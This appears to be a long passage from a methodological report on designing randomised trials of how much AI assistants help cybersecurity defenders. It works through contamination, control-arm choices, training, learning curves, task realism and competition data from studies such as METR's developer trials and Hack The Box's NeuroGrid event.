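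This kind of selection probably makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four, for an average saving of 23%. If the developer withholds two of those four, the average saving on the remaining eight tasks is about 16%. If the developer withholds all four, it is 5%. Randomisation can't correct this, because the developer withholds the tasks before the researchers assign them.

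The argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI will help with most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since its developers were wrong even about whether AI saved them time. But people can overestimate the benefit on every task and still rank the tasks roughly correctly, so METR's conclusion that its estimate is probably a lower bound is reasonable, though not certain.

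Tasks were also lost after randomisation, because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of these tasks. If developers abandoned the hardest ones, the remaining control tasks would take less time than the full set, which would again hide part of the gain from AI. Developers who ran AI agents also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while they waited.

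METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour between the trials, so some developers may have stayed away because of the money and not because they depended on AI. METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but the trial cannot separate the two. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster also doesn't cleanly measure progress in AI, because six of the original 16 developers are missing from the later group, and those who came back for a third of the pay may differ from those who didn't.

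Researchers could pay reluctant participants more to work without AI, but this may be expensive. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR calls this weak evidence because the sacrifice was hypothetical, an AI model estimated most of the salaries, and the answers varied enormously. Participants without AI must also be paid for more hours, and this cost is more predictable. If AI halves the time a task takes, a participant without it needs twice as many hours to finish the same work, and METR expects trials to become more expensive as that gap grows.

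Task selection is less of a problem in defender trials. Analysts normally take the next alert in the queue, and in simulated exercises the researchers choose the alerts, so analysts can't withhold those on which AI would help most. Analysts who rely on AI can still refuse to join or drop out early. METR lists fixed tasks and shorter, more intensive and perhaps better-paid experiments as possible improvements. It also considers assigning each person to one condition for the whole study. That would stop people from choosing tasks with the control condition in mind, but it would give those who dislike working without AI even more reason to stay away.

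Even defenders who agree to work without AI may be worse at it than they used to be. Becker and colleagues point out that programmers who use AI for a long time may lose some of their skill at working without it. Likewise, a SOC analyst who has relied on a model for two years to explain commands may be slower without one than before they started using it. A trial that bans AI would then measure how much the analyst now depends on it, and so overstate how much AI added to their original ability.

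### How contamination shrinks the measured gain

Even people who agree to work without AI may use it anyway. This is contamination, and its effect on the result follows from simple arithmetic. Let *s*₁ be the share of the treatment arm that uses AI, *s*₀ the share of the control arm that does, and *g* the true gain from using it. AI use raises the average of the treatment arm by *s*₁ × *g* and that of the control arm by *s*₀ × *g*. The trial measures the difference:

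Measured gain = *g* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

If 90% of the treatment arm and 30% of the control arm use AI, only 60% of the true gain appears in the result, so a true gain of 12 points would look like 7.2. Researchers who know the two shares can divide 7.2 by 0.6 to recover the 12, although this widens the confidence interval by the same factor.

The formula relies on several assumptions, and the correction can go wrong if any of them fails:

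- **The average gain is the same for users in both arms.** Suppose that 30% of people would gain 20 points from AI and use it in either arm, 60% would gain 8 points and use it only if their arm allows it, and 10% never use it. The average gain among users in the treatment arm is still 12 points, but the trial measures 4.8. Dividing by 0.6 gives 8 points, which is the gain for people whose AI use depended on their assignment.
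- **Both arms use equally good AI.** If the control participants who break the rules use an older assistant worth 8 points, the measured gain is 0.9 × 12 − 0.3 × 8 = 8.4. Dividing by 0.6 then gives 14 points, which is too high.
- **Assignment affects performance only through AI use.** Disappointment or rivalry in the control group would break this assumption.
- **AI use is all or nothing, and the researchers can measure it.** Someone who asks one question counts as much as someone who asks fifty, and people who have broken a rule may not admit it.

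Becker and colleagues checked compliance from recordings of developers' screens. Among the labelled recordings, developers used AI in about 84% of those where it was allowed and in 3 of the 54 (about 6%) where it was not. Applying the formula with this gap of 78 percentage points changes the 19% slowdown to about 24% for tasks where permission led the developer to use AI. Contamination makes a slowdown look smaller, just as it does a speedup. The correction is rough because the 84% does not count automatic code suggestions, which developers used on most of the tasks that allowed AI.

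Monitoring is harder in an online trial without recordings. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an experiment on office-style work, 31% of control participants left the page during the task. The researchers found direct evidence of possible AI use for 6% of the control group and sudden jumps in text length for another 7%. With 13% of the control group apparently using AI, the gap in AI use between the arms was 70 to 71 percentage points. The headline results compare participants by assigned arm, whether or not they used AI, so under the assumptions above they show about 70% of the gain from actual use.

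Whether AI use in the control arm counts as contamination depends on what the trial is for. In Bono and Xu's trial with IT administrators, a quarter of the control group used AI, which the rules allowed, so the result needed no correction for it. If the researchers had wanted to know what Copilot adds for people without AI, that use would have biased the result.

### Keeping AI out of the control arm

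*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a control arm limited to "2023 level online resources", such as the one Anthropic used, may now be hard to recreate. Control participants can get AI help through search results and web pages without opening a chatbot. The standard suggests that researchers restrict certain search engines or websites, as the Active Site trial did with firewalls, or find other workarounds.

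For a SOC, a "2023-level" control would mean removing AI from the security software as well as from the web. That may be hard when a vendor has built AI into the console, and it could leave analysts with a version of the product they have never used.

The practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* also described leaks that a firewall on a work computer would not stop. Control participants can use commercial AI tools at home in the evening, and a bonus for good results gives them a reason to do so. Participants who know one another can pass on what an AI told them. A one-afternoon trial largely avoids the first problem, but a trial that runs for weeks in a real SOC is exposed to both. *STREAM (ChemBio)* treats complete prevention as usually impossible. It recommends giving participants monitored devices, reporting the precautions and describing notable breaches.

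Analysts who share a room or a chat channel pass on information as part of their job, and forbidding this would make the trial less realistic. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way people influence one another. In a SOC, researchers could randomise whole shifts or teams, so that colleagues who talk to each other have the same tools.

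### What each remedy estimates

Researchers can respond to existing AI use in at least four ways. The table applies each to the invented example, assuming that half of the defenders already use the older assistant and that everyone scores 82 points with the new one.

| Design | Control arm | What the trial estimates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban AI | Usual tools, no AI | Everything the new assistant adds for people without AI | 12 |
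| Fix an older model | Usual tools and one named older assistant | The improvement from one assistant to the next | 4 |
| Add the new tool to current practice | Usual tools and whatever AI people already use | The gain for this group of defenders at this date | 8 |
| Randomise the date of rollout | Teams that get the new tool later | The gain over current practice during the wait | 8 |

Banning AI in the control group is the right choice for measuring AI's total contribution, such as when a government wants to estimate how much defenders would lose without it. A ban also suits organisations that have no AI yet. Because participants may refuse to work without AI or use it anyway, a ban works best in short exercises with fixed tasks, close supervision and good pay. Researchers should also report how much AI the control participants normally use, since regular users working without it are a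 poor model of analysts who have never used it.

If the control group uses an older model, nobody has to work without AI, so fewer people should refuse. The comparison also stays the same from one trial to the next if researchers fix the exact version. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version because companies often update their models, possibly in the middle of a study. But a vendor could make its new assistant look better by choosing a control model that most SOCs have already abandoned, and the supplier may withdraw a model that researchers hoped to use again.

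Adding the new tool to whatever AI tools people already use is the most realistic design for a SOC deciding what to buy. Few people have reason to refuse to take part, and ordinary AI use no longer counts as contamination. However, the result applies only to teams with similar habits, and it goes out of date as habits change. Researchers can make the result more useful by logging which tools each arm used and how often. They should also record whether the treatment group kept its old assistant or dropped it, because a team that has to pay for both needs a larger gain to justify the cost.

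Randomising the rollout date suits an organisation that intends to give the assistant to everyone but can't do so at once. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) used this approach in teaching. Some instructors introduced their AI tools in the assigned term, while the control instructors had to wait at least one term. Both groups received technical support and training in AI design, so support alone could not explain a difference between them. The instructors also supplied results from at least one earlier term, which help show whether the classes were similar to begin with.

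A company that runs many SOC teams could randomly choose which teams receive an assistant in January and which in April. A wave of attacks in February would affect both groups. The control teams would keep everything they already had and would know that they would get the assistant later. But while they waited, they might put off other improvements or start using a public chatbot.

The comparison also ends when the last teams receive the tool. In the university trial, every control instructor chose to introduce AI the following term, so no control group remained for measuring the long-term effect. To learn whether the benefit lasts a year, a company would have to make some teams wait a year, and their managers may not agree if the early results are good.

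A trial with three arms could give several of these answers at once. One arm would have no AI, another a fixed older model and the third the new assistant. In the invented example, researchers would find that the older model adds 8 points and the new one a further 4. A SOC without AI and a SOC considering an upgrade could both use the result. The arm without AI would still be the hardest to fill, so before randomisation researchers should ask volunteers whether they would accept whichever arm they are assigned, and report how many say no.

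## Practice with the assistant before measurement

Volunteers willing to join any arm may still be better prepared for one than another. An analyst in the control arm may have used log search for ten years, while one in the treatment arm may have first seen the assistant on the morning of the test. The difference between their results then reflects practice as well as tools.

### Three kinds of skill

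Skill with the assistant means knowing what to ask it, how to check its answers and when to ignore them. Skill with the usual tools means knowing how to use the console and the logs. Skill with the task means being able to tell an intrusion from a harmless anomaly, whatever the software. A veteran investigator can be very skilled at the task but have no skill with the assistant or the usual tools.

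The table shows how a shortage of each could change the result in the running invented example. It also covers the case of analysts who are out of practice at working without AI.

| What participants lack | Control arm | Treatment arm | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 82 | 12 |
| Practice with the assistant | 70 | 76 | 6 |
| Familiarity with the console | 60 | 78 | 18 |
| Experience of the task | 50 | 72 | 22 |
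| Recent practice without AI | 66 | 82 | 16 |

Inexperience with the assistant lowers only the treatment arm's score, which shrinks the measured gain. Inexperience with the console usually inflates the gain, because the assistant makes up for some of what outsiders don't know. A short trial with outsiders has both problems, and because the errors run in opposite directions, it could produce roughly the right figure by luck.

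Inexperience with the task usually inflates the gain too. Bono and Xu cite a field experiment with over 5,000 customer support agents, in which novices became 34% more productive with AI and highly skilled agents hardly improved. But *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* cites a study of small businesses in Kenya where strong performers benefited from AI advice and weak ones tended to do worse with it, perhaps because they could not tell which advice to ignore.

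### Controls who are used to having AI

Some experiments have tested what happens when people lose an assistant they have just used. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 354 people to solve 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, which already had the solutions. They then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three additional problems. The people who had used AI solved fewer of these and gave up more readily.

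However, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* found no such harm among 1,174 adults. After an office-style task, participants had to explain the root cause of the problem and answer two multiple-choice questions without AI. Those who had used AI did no worse than the controls. The questions were about work participants had just finished, whereas the fraction problems were new, so both results could be right.

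Performance with AI is also a poor guide to how someone will do without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who scored higher in a game with AI help tended to score lower in later rounds without it (a correlation of −0.31). *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. In both studies, people chose how much to rely on AI, so the results don't show that AI caused the difference. But researchers who use recent AI-assisted work to balance the arms of a defender trial could easily put the analysts who do worse without AI in the control arm.

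Puzzles and short tasks provide little evidence of how an analyst who has relied on AI for two years would perform without it. As a precaution, researchers can tell control participants in advance that they will work without AI and give them several practice cases. They should skip this step if the trial is meant to test the effect of the assistant suddenly failing, because the lack of practice is part of the problem under study.

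### An illustrative learning curve

A simple model shows how much the timing of a trial can matter. Let *R* be the time an analyst needs with the assistant divided by the time needed without it, and *h* the hours of practice with the assistant so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that:

*R*(*h*) = 0.75 + 0.40 × e^(−*h*/20)

The ratio starts at 1.15, so work at first takes 15% longer with the assistant. It falls towards 0.75, a saving of 25%. The time constant is 20 hours, so the gap between the ratio and 0.75 shrinks to about 37% of its size every 20 hours. The analyst breaks even when the second term falls to 0.25, at *h* = 20 × ln(0.40/0.25), or about 9.4 hours.

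| Hours of practice | Ratio | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 15% longer |
| 1 | 1.13 | 13% longer |
| 9.4 | 1.00 | None |
| 20 | 0.90 | 10% shorter |
| 30 | 0.84 | 16% shorter |
| 60 | 0.77 | 23% shorter |

Researchers who ran a one-hour trial would find an average ratio of 1.14 and report that the assistant slows analysts down by 14%. If analysts used the same assistant for two hours a day over 20 working days, the average ratio would be 0.92, a time saving of 8%. If the researchers counted only the last ten of those 40 hours, they would report a saving of 18%. A SOC manager would also want to know that analysts need about 20 hours to make up the time they lose at the start.

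Real assistants may have quite different learning curves. Users could be slower at first, as METR's software developers took 19% longer with AI, though probably not mainly because they lacked practice. By contrast, Microsoft's IT administrators needed about 30% less time with Copilot in a session of roughly two hours, so any initial slowdown must have been brief. Participants in the Active Site trial, reported by Hong and colleagues, had up to 156 hours in the laboratory, which gave them plenty of time to get used to their models.

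How much practice to allow depends on what the result is for. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, quote an interviewee who complains about people conflating how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use it after a few more years of learning. Another expects little uplift among people who have never used generative AI, but thinks the same people might succeed after six months of learning about it. A one-hour trial is informative about an analyst's first day with a tool, but a manager about to sign a three-year contract needs to know how well analysts will use it once they have had more practice.

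### Gains in the months after adoption

Microsoft's studies of live operations are the main evidence on how gains change with time in working SOCs. In the first, Bono and colleagues compared the change in incident resolution time at organisations that adopted Copilot with the change over the same period at organisations that had not. The estimated effect was close to zero in the first month, a reduction of about 13% in the second and a reduction of 30.13% in the third. Only the third-month estimate was statistically significant.

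Organisations chose whether to adopt Copilot, so the 30.13% figure is not a reliable estimate of Copilot's effect. The trend over the months is a little more informative, because a fixed difference between adopters and others would not by itself produce a growing gap. But adopters may also have been improving in other ways, such as by hiring staff or tuning alert rules.

The trend doesn't look much like the learning curve above either. On that curve, each month of steady use adds less than the month before, but the estimated reduction grew at least as much between the second and third months as between the first and second. With three noisy estimates, this could be chance. More analysts in each organisation could also have been starting to use Copilot, as happened with GPT-4 at eSentire, where the number of analysts using it rose from four to 25 in nine months. The monthly figures would then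 reflect the tool's spread through a team as well as each user's growing skill.

Bono, Grana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in Live Operations*, used a similar approach with other outcomes and found a less consistent pattern. The reduction in how often teams reopened incidents was largest in the third month, but the number of alerts per incident showed no steady trend.

Banstola and colleagues ran a longer study at a university SOC, where experienced analysts could use the researchers' AI companion on real alerts for four months. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time per ticket. The baseline was the analysts' own reports of how long manual work took, and there was no control group. The heaviest users may also have been the people the companion suited best, so the estimate is weak evidence of how practice would affect the others.

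### Trials that vary the training

The consulting trial is useful here because it randomised brief training separately from access to AI. It assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with no AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on writing good prompts. About half of the consultants worked on 18 product development tasks that suited GPT-4. The rest worked on a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong without careful guidance.

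| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality on suitable tasks (of 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Correct on the unsuitable task | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Time on the unsuitable task | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

On the suitable tasks, the overview added 0.18 points to a gain of 1.3, a small but statistically significant improvement. On the unsuitable task, consultants who had seen it were right less often than those with GPT-4 alone. That difference was significant only at the 10% level, so it may be due to chance. But the times suggest that the overview may have led people to rely on GPT-4 more, which helped when its answers were good and hurt when they were not. Current models would probably solve that business case, but a SOC still has some cases that its assistant gets wrong.

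A different kind of training might avoid the problem. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students who had taken a lesson in AI literacy were less likely to accept suggested prompts unchanged and judged the AI's answers more accurately. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial received something similar on a smaller scale when they learned how often the agent's verdicts were correct.

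Training can also affect whether people use the assistant. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, randomly assigned 164 law students to take an exam without AI, with optional access to a language model, or with optional access and about ten minutes of training. Compared with untrained access, training raised use of the model from 26% to 41% and grades by 0.27 points, about a third of a letter grade. Access without training did not improve grades, so a trial comparing only untrained access with no AI would have missed the benefit.

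Chen and Bao's estimates suggest that training worked mainly by persuading more students to use the model, though the confidence intervals are wide. But if the whole benefit went to the extra 15% who used it, each of them would have gained 0.27 ÷ 0.15 = 1.8 grade points, or about two letter grades. That seems too much for ten minutes of training, so the training may also have helped students who would have used the model anyway, or chance may have exaggerated the effect. The learning curve leaves out any effect of training on how many people use the assistant, because it assumes that everyone in the treatment arm does.

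Two trials with doctors can't be compared directly, though they appear to show a much larger effect of training. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues, who gave their 50 doctors no training in using AI. The doctors scored 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors in Pakistan scored 71.4% with AI and 42.6% without. All had first completed 20 hours of training in using AI, according to LUMS, a Pakistani university whose staff worked on the trial.

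The Pakistani doctors had more room to improve, which explains only part of their larger gain. They gained about half of the points they had been missing, while the doctors in Goh's trial gained about 8% of theirs. The trials also used different models, cases and doctors, and neither compared trained AI users with untrained ones. Training may have caused the larger gain, but only a trial that randomised training could establish that.

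### Training the control arm as well

If researchers train only the treatment arm, they measure the combined effect of the assistant and the training. This can be the right choice, because a SOC that buys an assistant will usually teach its analysts to use it, and would not otherwise have sent them on a course in log search.

The drawback is that a practice session with the assistant can also make participants better at the task itself, for example if they work through sample investigations. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises a trial in which 95 students reviewed construction engineering with lecture slides alone or with AI. On a later test without AI, students who had followed a structured way of prompting scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than the slides-only group, while those who had used AI without that structure scored only 0.09 higher.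 If practice similarly improves analysts' skill at the task and only the treatment group receives it, the measured effect of the assistant will include a gain that would remain without it.

Giving the control arm the same number of training hours on its own tools offsets much of the advantage the treatment arm gets from extra training time. Suppose a four-hour course on the assistant brings the treatment arm to 82 points, and four hours of training on log search and playbooks raises the control arm from 70 to 73. The measured gain is 12 points if only the treatment arm is trained and 9 if both are. A SOC with a fixed training budget should use the 9-point figure, because it could have spent those hours on its existing tools.

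Training both arms matters most when participants are new to the console, because otherwise the assistant gets credit for making up for missing instruction. Equal hours may not bring equal benefits, since an analyst who has used the same console for ten years will learn little from another four hours on it. In that case, though, the control arm's score barely moves, and the two designs give nearly the same answer. Bono and Xu gave both arms some training by showing them how to find the relevant pages in the console, and gave the treatment arm additional instructions on Copilot.

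Equal training time for both arms is therefore a good default, provided the control arm's course is useful. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment on AI literacy and persuasion, the control group watched a video on the history of AI while the treatment group trained. A video like that would keep a control group of security analysts occupied but would not help them investigate alerts.

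Researchers could also train everyone on both the assistant and the usual tools before randomisation, though this takes more staff time. The Pakistani trial did this for the assistant only. Nobody knows during the training who will be in which arm, so neither the teachers nor the participants can favour one. However, participants who then have to work without the assistant may be disappointed, having just learned to use it.

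Training before randomisation also lets researchers test each person's skill with the assistant and randomise separately within stronger and weaker groups, one of the remedies that Paskov and colleagues collected. Job experience is not a reliable substitute for this test. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a randomised experiment on self-study, skill in questioning the model and checking its output predicted who gained from AI, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of that skill gained little or even did worse.

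Whichever design they choose, researchers should report how many hours each arm practised and give the results for each session. They should compare the arms within each session, because controls also improve as they get to know a simulated organisation. If the gap is still widening at the end, the average across sessions understates what practised users would gain. If it is narrowing, the assistant may have been making up for knowledge of the organisation that the controls have since acquired.

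## How realistic the tasks are

Good tools and long practice help the control arm only if the task lets people use them. Suppose a trial asks analysts to explain a script shown on the screen. Searching logs and knowing the organisation won't help, so the control arm works much as an internet-only control would, even if the researchers supplied all the usual tools. If the trial instead asked whether the script had run on any of the organisation's computers, a log search might answer that in a minute, and the assistant would have less to add.

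Researchers therefore can't choose the control arm first and the tasks later. Uplift depends on the mix of tasks as well as the two sets of resources being compared, so the earlier formula should strictly be Uplift(*a*, *b*, *t*), where *t* is the mix. In the Cloud Security Alliance trial, for instance, *t* was two alerts that a first check had already flagged.

### How simplified tasks change the gain

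Trial tasks are usually simpler than real work. The table gives the likely effect of six common simplifications.

| Simplification | Likely change in the measured gain | When the change reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Too many of the alerts are real threats | Smaller, because the assistant has fewer false alarms to clear | The assistant mainly helps to investigate real attacks |
| The organisation has no history or local habits | Larger, because experienced staff can't use what they know | The assistant would have read past cases and internal documents |
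| Nobody interrupts | Smaller, because analysts never need help resuming a half-finished case | The assistant needs frequent attention, which an interrupted analyst can't give |
| Time is ample | Smaller for accuracy, because controls catch up by working longer | Hurried analysts would accept the assistant's mistakes |
| Few tools are available | Larger, because the assistant does the missing tools' work | The assistant needs those tools to work well |
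| The tasks are very easy or very hard | Smaller in percentage points | Researchers report a ratio, which can be large when almost everyone fails |

Most of these directions are guesses. The first has some support from Bono's calculation for the phishing trial, in which the agent's advantage shrank as the share of malicious emails rose.

The share of alerts that are real attacks can determine which assistant saves more time. Suppose analysts spend 5 minutes on a false alarm and 40 minutes on a real attack. One assistant cuts the time for each false alarm to 1 minute, and another halves the time for each real attack. If 2 alerts in 100 are real, the first assistant saves 69% of the analysts' time and the second saves 7%. If 40 in 100 are real, the first saves 13% and the second saves 42%. A SOC where 2 alerts in 100 are real would therefore buy the wrong assistant if it relied on a trial where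 40 in 100 were.

Real threats are rare in realistic data. *DEFENGRAPH* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day exercise on a simulated port in which monitoring software raised over 6.1 million alerts. The eight defenders opened 326 tickets, or about one for every 19,000 alerts. Many alerts are also repeats. *CyberAlly* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 60,000 alert messages of about 2,500 distinct types from a two-day exercise used to develop an assistant for defenders.

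The port exercise also shows the exception for missing context. When an AI system looked up past cases to interpret a login on a Linux server, it retrieved a ticket about an unrelated Windows login and gave flawed advice. After Wang, Moore and colleagues supplied better-chosen information about the network and earlier incidents, the share of the defenders' recorded actions that GPT-4o also recommended rose from 52% to 72%. A trial in an organisation with no history would not show that improvement.

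Time limits can change the measured gain from AI assistance even when the tools stay the same. In the running invented example, the control group scores 70 and the assisted group scores 82. If another hour raised the control group to 78 and the assisted group only to 84, the gain would fall from 12 points to 6. Researchers should base the time limit on how long a SOC can realistically spend on the case.

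### Floor and ceiling effects

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that almost everyone fails, with or without AI. A ceiling effect occurs when the control group already succeeds, which leaves the assistant little to improve. Either effect can hide the benefit of a useful assistant. The harder attack chains in the RAND trial and the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory both had floor effects.

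Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant triples the odds of success on every task:

| Success without the assistant | Success with it | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 42.9% | 22.9 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 75.0% | 25.0 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 | 1.03 |

The assistant multiplies the odds of success by the same factor in every row, but the gain in percentage points is largest in the middle and the ratio of success rates is largest at the floor. At the ceiling, the gain is only 3.3 points, but the failure rate falls from 5% to 1.7%, which could matter a lot to a SOC if each failure is a missed intrusion.

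Researchers can use a pilot to find tasks on which about half of the controls succeed. A difference is easiest to detect on these tasks, but they aren't typical of the work in a shift. If 80% of a SOC's cases resemble the bottom row, 15% the third row and 5% the first, the average gain is about 6.5 points, but a trial of medium tasks alone would show a gain of 25. Researchers should report the gain at each level of difficulty so that a SOC can weight the results by its own mix of cases.

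### A trial with reverse engineers

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its original source code. Defenders use it to analyse malware and to find flaws in software. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) began with a survey of 153 practitioners who had used language models for this work. About a third used them often or always, and another third sometimes. Most (68%) found them occasionally beneficial, 25% highly advantageous and 7% unhelpful. The most common use was summarising what a function (a self-contained block of code) does.

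The researchers built an AI plugin around the six uses that practitioners reported, and added a chat box. They then recruited 24 experts and 24 novices from the respondents. Participants chose these labels themselves, but the experts averaged six years of experience and the novices two. Everyone worked in IDA Pro, a professional decompiler, which turns machine code into something closer to readable source code.

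Each person analysed two programs, one with the AI plugin and one without it, in random order. This crossover design needs fewer people than separate arms. One program was a server with its own communication protocol, and the other was an encrypted file manager. Each had 26 functions and over 400 lines of code. Participants explained in writing how someone could read a secret file, and two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8. The work took 109 hours in total.

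The main outcome was an "understanding rate", the score divided by the minutes worked. Novices averaged 0.04 points a minute without AI and 0.07 with it, an improvement of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates (P = 0.03). Their rate with AI did not differ significantly from the experts' rate. The experts' own gain from AI was small and not statistically significant.

The 98% gain is probably correct, although the paper elsewhere gives the novices' rate without AI as 0.06, which would reduce the gain to less than 20%. The 0.06 is probably an average over both conditions, because it is about midway between 0.04 and 0.07, and the novice score beside it, 3.12, matches the average of all the novices' explanations, with and without AI.

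The rate also rewards people who stop early. Someone who earns 2 points in 20 minutes has a rate of 0.10, while someone who earns 6 points in 100 minutes has a rate of 0.06 but understands the program far better. A team looking for a dangerous flaw would usually prefer the second person.

### How the programs and tools affected the result

AI helped most with standard code. Experts with AI worked more than twice as fast as those without it on four functions that implement well-known algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, but took at least three times as long on two custom functions. The AI named standard functions correctly more often than people did (85% against 66%). It named other functions correctly less often (57% against 65%), though that difference may be chance. At these rates, AI would name more functions correctly than people only in programs where more than about 30% of functions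 are standard. In the trial, 13 of the 50 functions (26%) were standard.

The scoring also suited AI, because recognising standard algorithms earned three of the eight points for one program and two of the eight for the other. The gain could be much smaller for malware made up mostly of custom code.

The AI plugin misled three participants into reporting a memory flaw that did not exist, and they spent more than three times the average time on the functions concerned. But mistakes were no more common overall with AI, since ten explanations in each condition contained at least one. Participants who more often asked the plugin to find vulnerabilities also scored lower, but this is weaker evidence of harm, because people who were already stuck may have been more likely to ask.

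Neither arm could run the programs. That ruled out dynamic analysis, in which an engineer watches a program as it runs, often pausing it with a debugger. Participants also had no advanced non-AI tools, such as symbolic execution, which calculates which inputs lead to a given point in the code. Basque and colleagues chose programs to fit these limits, leaving out code that people can understand only by running it. They excluded one participant who had used dynamic analysis anyway.

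The restriction probably inflated the gain for novices. A debugger provides some of the same help as the AI. For example, an engineer can feed text into an unfamiliar function and recognise the output as Base64. The inflation may be modest, since many novices would struggle to use a debugger well. It is less clear whether the restriction raised or lowered the gain for experts. A debugger would have helped them without AI, but it would also have helped them check the AI's claims. Anyone who suspected a memory flaw could have tried to trigger it and quickly learned that it wasn't there.

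Basque and colleagues ran the trial in 2024 and 2025 and offered models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far less capable than current ones. AI agents can now operate debuggers themselves, so a ban on running programs would limit the assistant as well as the people. The experts' small gain is therefore a poor guide to what they would gain today, especially with their full set of tools.

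### What a competition loses without random assignment

Hack The Box, a company that runs cybersecurity training and competitions, has results from many more people but did not assign them at random. Its NeuroGrid competition in November 2025 lasted 72 hours and had 36 challenges. The company's report on the results, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, compares 120 AI-assisted teams with 958 human-only teams. Across all active teams, the AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams. Among the top 5% of each group, it was 1.69 times as high.

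Teams chose to enter either a human-only event or an AI event. diemoeve, in *Neurogrid CTF*, describes entering the human-only event alone and finishing in the top four. 0ca (2025), in *Neurogrid CTF*, entered the AI event with largely autonomous agents, solved no challenges by hand and mainly prompted the agents to keep going when they gave up. To some extent, then, the competition compared people with AI agents, which is different from measuring how much an assistant helps a person.

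People who can connect an AI agent to a competition platform may be more skilled or more committed than the average entrant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that committed teams solve 20% of challenges without AI and casual teams solve 8%. If one in six human-only teams is committed, the human-only average is 10%. If every AI team is committed and AI raises their rate from 20% to 25%, the average AI team will solve 2.5 times as many challenges as the average human-only team, but only 1.25 times as many as it would have solved without AI.

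The published figures suggest that the two groups may have differed in this way. More than half of the human-only teams (517 of 958) solved nothing, compared with just over a quarter of the AI teams (33 of 120). Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without it, a ratio of only 1.7. Excluding the teams that solved nothing doesn't remove the bias, though, because AI may be the reason some teams solved their first challenge.

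The ratio also depends on the method of averaging. Including the teams that solved nothing gives average rates of about 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7. Hack The Box instead averaged the ratios for each challenge, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few human teams solved.

This floor effect complicates the company's claim that AI's advantage peaks on medium tasks. The average ratio was 2.40 on very easy challenges, 3.89 on medium ones and 2.97 on hard ones. But AI teams solved 42.6% of very easy challenges against 19.1% for human teams, and 20.1% of easy ones against 5.9%. From very easy to easy challenges, the ratio rose while the gap shrank from 23.5 percentage points to 14.2. There was also a ceiling effect, because the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

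Comparing the top 5% of each group doesn't solve the selection problem. That is 6 AI teams and about 48 human-only teams, and teams with the same rank in two differently recruited groups may not be equally skilled. The ratios also varied greatly by type of task, from 1.68 in forensics to 5.15 in secure coding, both of which are close to defenders' work.

Sources disagree on whether AI made teams faster. In the company's report, AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were marginally slower. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower. Even if the sources agreed, the figure would be hard to interpret because only teams that solved a challenge have a time for it. If AI helps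 weaker teams solve challenges they would otherwise have failed, their slow times make the AI group look slower.

Later competitions have the same weakness, because teams chose for themselves whether to use AI. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in a 2026 contest had registered AI agents, but the company acknowledges that this does not prove the agents caused the stronger results. UMass CTF's *UMassCTF 2026* (2026) announced a regular division and an "Old Fashioned" one with identical challenges, but teams chose which to enter. Organisers could estimate AI's effect much better by asking which teams would accept either division and assigning those teams at random.

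### Exercises against live attackers

Competition challenges stay the same while people work on them, but real intruders react to what defenders do. Live defence exercises fall between a laboratory task and a real incident. In these exercises, "blue" teams defend a simulated network for several days while "red" teams attack it.

The largest exercise is Locked Shields, which a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia organises. SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026) reports more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations. At the rehearsal in March, 16 blue teams faced about 6,000 attacks. Pihelgas, who took part, describes constant pressure to decide what could wait while the teams also wrote situation reports, dealt with the media and kept services running. Such an exercise includes the interruptions and time pressure that most trials leave out.

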